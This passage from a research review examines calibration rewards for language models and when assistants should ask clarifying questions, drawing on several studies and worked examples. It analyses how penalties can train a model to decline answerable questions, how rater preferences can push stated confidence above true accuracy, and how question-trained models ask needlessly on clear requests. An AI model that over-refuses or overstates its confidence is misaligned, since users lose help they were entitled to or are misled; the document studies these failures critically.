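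They blame the model's starting habits. Before this training, Qwen3-8B and two other finished models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, so a low number that almost never appears is unlikely to become more common. The model can still reduce its average error by moving between a few high numbers. Damani and colleagues may have seen AUROC rise because they started from a base model with different habits, although their tasks differed too.

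To fix this, Wang and colleagues added an imitation stage before reinforcement learning. They drew 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses were right, the right ones had a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target still matched the success rate of 0.6. They then balanced the examples so that each confidence level appeared equally often, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning only from correct responses. Adding this stage improved both calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, with similar accuracy.

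In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) extended Tian and colleagues' finding that models become less overconfident when they consider several guesses. They trained models to list the possible answers with probabilities that add up to 100%, including "none of the above" when the list might be incomplete. On questions without fixed options, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.254 when trained with RLCR to state a single confidence, and its accuracy was about the same. The method works less well when the possible answers are hard to predict.

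### Answers without a key

All these rewards require checking whether the answer is right. This is usually possible for a mathematics problem or a trivia question, but a biography or a piece of advice contains many claims and has no single correct version. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard both confidence and correctness as unsolved problems for such answers, and they recommend reporting calibration on simpler tasks in the meantime.

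Kalai and colleagues' theory can count a biography as wrong if it contains any falsehood, but this is too crude to be of much use. If a biography makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A confidence of 60% for the whole text would be well calibrated, but the reader would not know which claims to check. The theory also leaves out questions whose meaning depends on something only the user knows, where asking for clarification may be better than declining to answer.

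### Declining too often

A penalty for errors can also teach a model to decline questions it could have answered. Suppose a model is right 46% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are right. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 1, answering 100 questions scores 46 − 54 = −8, while declining them all scores 0. Training on this reward would push the model towards never answering. It would then produce few answers to learn from, much as models that rarely state low confidence get little practice at doing so.

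A lower penalty would encourage more answers, but also more errors. Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which varies with the question and the user. They consider this impractical for a benchmark and propose stating a confidence threshold, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. RLCR avoids this choice during training because the model always answers and states its confidence. Users can then decide whether 60% is enough, which it may be for a pub quiz but not for a drug dose.

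Guo and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for flagging doubt while still answering. The model could write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning, which could prompt another program to look up evidence. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Under these rewards, using the marker earns more on average when the chance of being right is below about 57%.

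The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of questions, which still left about two in five errors unmarked. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses with a properly completed answer line also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%. Since the researchers read the answer from that line, better formatting could account for the whole gain in accuracy.

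### Raters who still prefer confidence

Developers often combine a calibration reward with other rewards, some of which may favour confident wording. Even a small preference for confidence can undo much of what the calibration reward achieves. Suppose a developer adds a reward model's score to the RLCR reward, and this score rises steadily by 0.4 points as stated confidence goes from 0% to 100%. The model then maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence 20 percentage points above its actual chance of being right, so it would state 80% when that chance is 60%.

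Replacing the raters with an LLM judge may not remove this preference. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that such judges favour longer answers and often mark fluent falsehoods as correct. Users also rely more on answers that sound confident, so a model trained on their ratings may get lower ratings when it expresses justified doubt.

Some researchers have tried to correct the reward model itself. According to Damani and colleagues, Leng and colleagues (2025) included stated confidence scores in the reward model's training. This helps only if the training data favours high confidence when an answer is right and low confidence when it is wrong. Damani and colleagues also cite Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), who based a model's reward on how confident a listener took its answer to be. This method applies to ordinary wording as well as percentages, so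 it is closer to how people use assistants. With either method, a developer has to know which answers are right before training the reward model or listener, and raters' preferences alone don't provide that information.

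## Whether trained models ask their users questions

A model can have all the relevant facts and still be unable to tell what its user wants. Someone who asks why the sky is blue may need an explanation for a small child or for a physics exam. Stating 60% confidence in one reading would be honest but not very helpful, because the user knows which reading is right and the model could ask.

### Why an assistant would ask

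*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this situation as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the person wants, and the person benefits from teaching it, although neither is a goal in itself. A robot learning to make coffee might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for.

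Another of their examples shows how much an answer can be worth. A robot makes office supplies for someone who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Making 90 of one item is worth 45 on average, while making 50 of each is always worth 50, so a robot that can't find out more about θ should make 50 of each. If the person told it the exact value of θ, it could choose the best option and average about 68. The robot should therefore ask if asking reduces that average by less than about 18.

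Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a two-phase version, in which the robot first learns from the person and then acts alone. Since it gets no new evidence about the reward in the second phase, it can only do what is best on average, given what it already believes.

### How single-turn scores discourage questions

Ordinary RLHF similarly separates learning the reward from maximising it. The score for a response already averages over what different users might have meant by the request, so the policy has no uncertainty about its goal left to resolve. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that training for highly rated single responses discourages a model from asking questions or staying uncertain about what the user wants.

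Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a correct answer is worth 1 point. Guessing the more likely reading earns 0.6 points on average. Asking leads to a correct answer but takes the user's time and effort. If we deduct 0.1 points for that, asking earns 0.9. With that deduction, asking is better whenever the more likely reading has a probability below 90%.

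Raters who see only one turn don't see the answer that a clarifying question would lead to. If their choices give a direct answer a score of 0.6 and a clarifying question 0.3, training favours guessing. A model that asks half the time before training would ask only 5% of the time under the KL-penalised solution at β = 0.1. If the scores instead reflected the whole conversation, at 0.6 for guessing and 0.9 for asking, the same model would ask 95% of the time.

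A fixed reward can therefore still encourage questions if it covers what happens after the user replies and depends on what that user wanted. The result also depends on how often the starting model asks. If it asks only 2% of the time, the whole-conversation score raises this to just 29% at the same β. Developers may need to show a model examples of good questions before reinforcement learning can make it ask much more often.

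### Requests that leave something out

In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) examined how often real requests are unclear. They sampled 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations, and had GPT-4 label each one. A request counted as critically underspecified if it would be hard to answer well without the missing information. One example was "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why."

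The paper gives the share of such requests as "more than 23%" in its text and "over 25%" in its conclusion. But its chart appears to show 142 sufficiently specified requests, 349 with minor gaps, 108 with critical gaps and one labelling error. If so, 18% of requests had critical gaps, and the 23% figure matches the share that were sufficiently specified.

Neither figure is precise, because GPT-4 was poor at recognising critical gaps. When Herlihy and colleagues tested it on 1,200 artificial requests, it found only about 28 of the 202 that were critically underspecified. The real share could therefore be higher than 18%, although the artificial requests came from templates and may not resemble what people write.

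The researchers also tested GPT-4, which asked questions and hedged its answers more often as requests became vaguer. Direct answers were still its most common response at every level of vagueness, even when critical information was missing. In a test with film recommendations, asking first produced nothing useful in the first turn but led to better recommendations in the next, especially for the vaguest requests. The questions were also shorter than the direct answers.

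When GPT-4 was told to ask about important missing factors and otherwise answer directly, it asked questions about vague requests and gave better recommendations. Telling it only to consider whether it had enough information changed little. So its failure to ask was at least partly due to its default behaviour rather than an inability to think of questions.

### Is single-turn rating the cause?

Herlihy and colleagues blame this default on raters who judge one turn at a time and may not want what real users want. They call this a conjecture, although their conclusion says the paper explains how the problem stems from the rating process. They tested only the finished GPT-4, so they couldn't tell whether it had asked more questions before RLHF. Its habit of answering directly might have come from training on example answers, or from the text it trained on before that.

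Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected the same cause and came closer to testing it. They used short factual questions to which human annotators had given one or more answers, depending on how the annotators interpreted the question. For each answer, they simulated a user who expected it. If the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied and the model then answered the original question. The clarifying question scored well if it led to the answers the users expected.

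The researchers first trained models to imitate clarifying questions written by GPT-4. They then used DPO, ranking the questions in two ways. One ranking came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, and the other was based on the answers each question eventually led to. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of expected answers a model gave with the share of its answers that were right.

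| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with single-turn scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, DPO with later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking questions by later answers worked better than ranking them by single-turn scores for all three models. This supports the idea that a good question is hard to recognise from one turn. But both rankings compared questions only with other questions, so the experiment doesn't show that single-turn scores favour answers over questions.

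The models in the last row could either ask a question or answer directly. Training that compared questions with direct answers, and favoured the direct answer in a tie, raised the share of requests on which Llama 2 asked a question from 12% to 56%. The other two models showed smaller increases. Zhang and colleagues did not train a matching version on single-turn comparisons between questions and answers, which is the most needed test of the conjecture.

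The simulated users also had an unrealistic advantage, because each had access to the answer it was looking for, while real users usually know only what they meant to ask. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have hinted at it. On questions with only one annotated answer, Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 when it answered directly to 38.3 in the best version. Clearer intentions alone can hardly explain that increase.

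### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to longer tasks. It scored each response by simulating ways the conversation might continue and averaging the scores of those conversations. Each conversation earned points for completing the task and for engaging the user, as judged by another language model, and lost points for length. GPT-4o mini played the user, with a goal hidden from the model being trained.

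One coding example shows why the later turns matter. A user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The first response wrote the code at once, assuming that the user wanted lowercase text with common words removed. The second asked about these and other choices before writing any code. When a language model scored only the immediate response for helpfulness, the first scored higher. A check for correct code gave both zero, because the first was wrong and the second contained no solution. Simulating the next two or three turns gave the second a much higher score, because its questions led to code that passed every test. The same thing happened to the bare question in the invented example above, but the coding example is a single case and its judge was not a person.

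The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on writing, coding and mathematics, and compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt to ask questions. Their best-known figure is an 18.5% average relative improvement over the better of these two. With the training method that worked best overall, the share of code that passed its tests rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, accuracy in mathematics rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and similarity to a target document rose from 35.0 to 36.8 on a scale of 100.

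They also tested the assistants with 201 people who were writing a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Compared with people who used the original model, those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster. People who used the model prompted to ask questions took longer than either group. One participant complained that this model "asked me the same questions over and over".

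This is good evidence that a model trained on whole conversations can ask questions without wasting people's time. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, since the training also changed the model's suggestions and the length of its replies. The participants were paid and had to complete at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show how many ordinary users would have left when the assistant asked a question.

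### Rewarding questions about missing details

A developer can also reward a question directly for what it asks about. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, a test built from existing exam questions in mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning. In half of the test's 800 conversations, a language model had removed important details or made them vague, and had listed what was missing. In the other half, the details remained but the user confidently stated something false. A second language model played the user, revealed missing details only when the tested model asked for them, and graded the final answer.

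They used a similar set-up to train Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning. For questions with missing details, the rewards were:

- 1 point for asking about every missing detail, or 0.8 for asking about some of them
- −0.8 for asking about none of them
- −2 for answering when the model should still have been gathering information
- 1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for still asking on the last turn

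On AskBench questions with missing details, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The model obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 12.4% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 11.8%, which suggests that strong models also tend to answer without asking.

But Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of these questions correctly. In at least about 44% of cases, it must have been right without all the details that AskBench treats as necessary. It may have guessed them, recognised the exam question, or not needed them, so rarely asking on this test is not always a fault.

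Some of the training results also look too good. The version trained on false claims scored 99.2% on the complete medical questions, up from 65.3% before training and above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Such a large gain in such a small model could mean that the training data overlapped with the test or that the grading was too lenient. Zhao and colleagues relied mainly on one judge model for both training and evaluation, though they report that other judges mostly agreed with it on final answers.

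### Needless questions

Training a model to ask more often can also make it ask when a request is already clear. Two of these studies tested models on both unclear and clear requests. Wu and colleagues used Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short texts in which people had labelled each question as ambiguous or clear. Zhao and colleagues used IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions for AI agents.

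| Test | Model | Asked when unclear | Answered directly when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | GPT-4o | 15% | 96% |
| Abg-CoQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 90% |
| Abg-CoQA | CollabLLM | 53% | 72% |
| IN3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 100% |
| IN3 | GPT-4.1 | 18% | 100% |
| IN3 | Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 100% |
| IN3 | Qwen2.5 7B, trained on missing details | 94% | 63% |
| IN3 | Qwen2.5 7B, trained on false claims | 100% | 50% |

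The IN3 figures are all consistent with a sample of 17 vague instructions and 8 clear ones, so a single instruction changes the last column by 12.5 points. But on both tests, all three models trained to ask became more likely to question vague requests and less likely to answer clear ones.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often requests are unclear. Suppose a needed question gains 0.3 points, as in the earlier example, and a needless one loses 0.1. CollabLLM's behaviour on Abg-CoQA would then be better than the original Llama model's if more than about 14% of requests were ambiguous. If the critical share among the OpenAssistant requests was 18%, the benefit would be small. A user who makes mostly precise requests would be better off with the original model.

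The rewards in Zhao and colleagues' training help explain the needless questions. Their method removes details from the training questions, so the model is nearly always penalised for answering immediately and gets little practice at recognising a complete request. Zhang and colleagues address this by favouring direct answers in a tie, but their model was still only slightly better than chance at matching people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous (53.7% against 52.1% for Llama 2).

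Instructions alone, without further training, can change how often a model asks questions. In a stricter version of the IN3 test, which required models to use their first turn for clarification, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of asking about vague instructions rose from 12% to 71%. Under the same rule, it immediately answered 387 of the 400 AskBench questions that contained false claims, and scored 1%. That score is weak evidence about its judgement, because those questions still contained everything needed to answer them.

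### Users who don't reply

These studies mostly assume that users will answer. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users always tolerate questions and answer truthfully, whereas real users may leave or may not know what they want. They cite earlier studies in which people engaged with clarifying questions from search engines and older conversational systems, but had not tested this with chatbots based on language models.

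In the earlier example, the request had a 60% reading and a 40% reading. If a user who doesn't reply gets nothing, a bare question is worth more than a guess only when more than 70% of users reply. The model can also answer the likelier reading and ask whether the user meant the other. If half of users reply and the extra reading lowers the value of this combined response by 0.1, it is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the guess and 0.4 for the bare question. Answering before asking works for an explanation of the sky, but not for an action that the model can't undo, such as deleting files.

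### Weighing a question against acting

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tried to make this calculation for each request. Their method, REVOIR, applies the idea of an assistance game to existing language models without any training:

1. The model lists several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
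2. It proposes actions and estimates how good each would be under each possible intention.
3. It proposes questions, simulates the user's replies, and estimates how much better its next action would be after each reply.
4. It asks only if the expected result, minus the cost of asking and replying, is better than the expected result of acting now.

As with questions to raters, a question to the user is worth nothing if no reply would change what the model does next.

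REVOIR also considers whether the user can correct a mistake. The table uses the same request as before, with a 60% chance that the first guess is right and a penalty of 0.1 for asking.

| If the first guess is wrong | Act now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| The user can't correct it | 0.60 | **0.90** |
| A correction costs 0.5 | 0.80 | **0.90** |
| A correction costs 0.2 | **0.92** | 0.90 |

When mistakes are easy to correct, guessing is better than asking, even though the guess is wrong 40% of the time. An assistant drafting a short email may therefore be right not to ask what tone the user wants.

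In a simulated household task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44%, although it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6% better than always asking. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR often answered first when simulated users could correct answers with little effort. Language models again played the users, and the researchers set the values for users' effort, so the results don't show how much effort a question takes for a real person.

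### Agents on long tasks

An assistant can sometimes learn what someone wants by watching what they do. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one to help build houses in a version of Minecraft. The assistant didn't know the plan, and neither player could speak. It reduced a simulated human partner's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71% to 80%. When it built a wall too high and a person removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. An assistant trained with ordinary PPO did much worse. Most of its early guesses about where to put a block were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

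Coding agents can also learn a lot from existing files and from a user's edits, but some choices depend on preferences that only the user knows. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of misunderstanding a requirement, and would waste an hour of work if it did. The expected loss is 12 minutes, so it should ask if a question takes 5 minutes of the user's time. It shouldn't interrupt the user about a variable name that takes a minute to change. A question is less useful later, since the agent may already have built on the wrong assumption, but an agent that asks at the start may ask something it could have learned from the files. If the user is away, the agent can often continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the reply.

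Models don't seem to learn when to ask for clarification by reasoning longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually gives the model a complete problem and nobody to ask, but the researchers didn't test how training affected the result. Their experiments covered question answering and simulated housework, so coding agents may behave differently.
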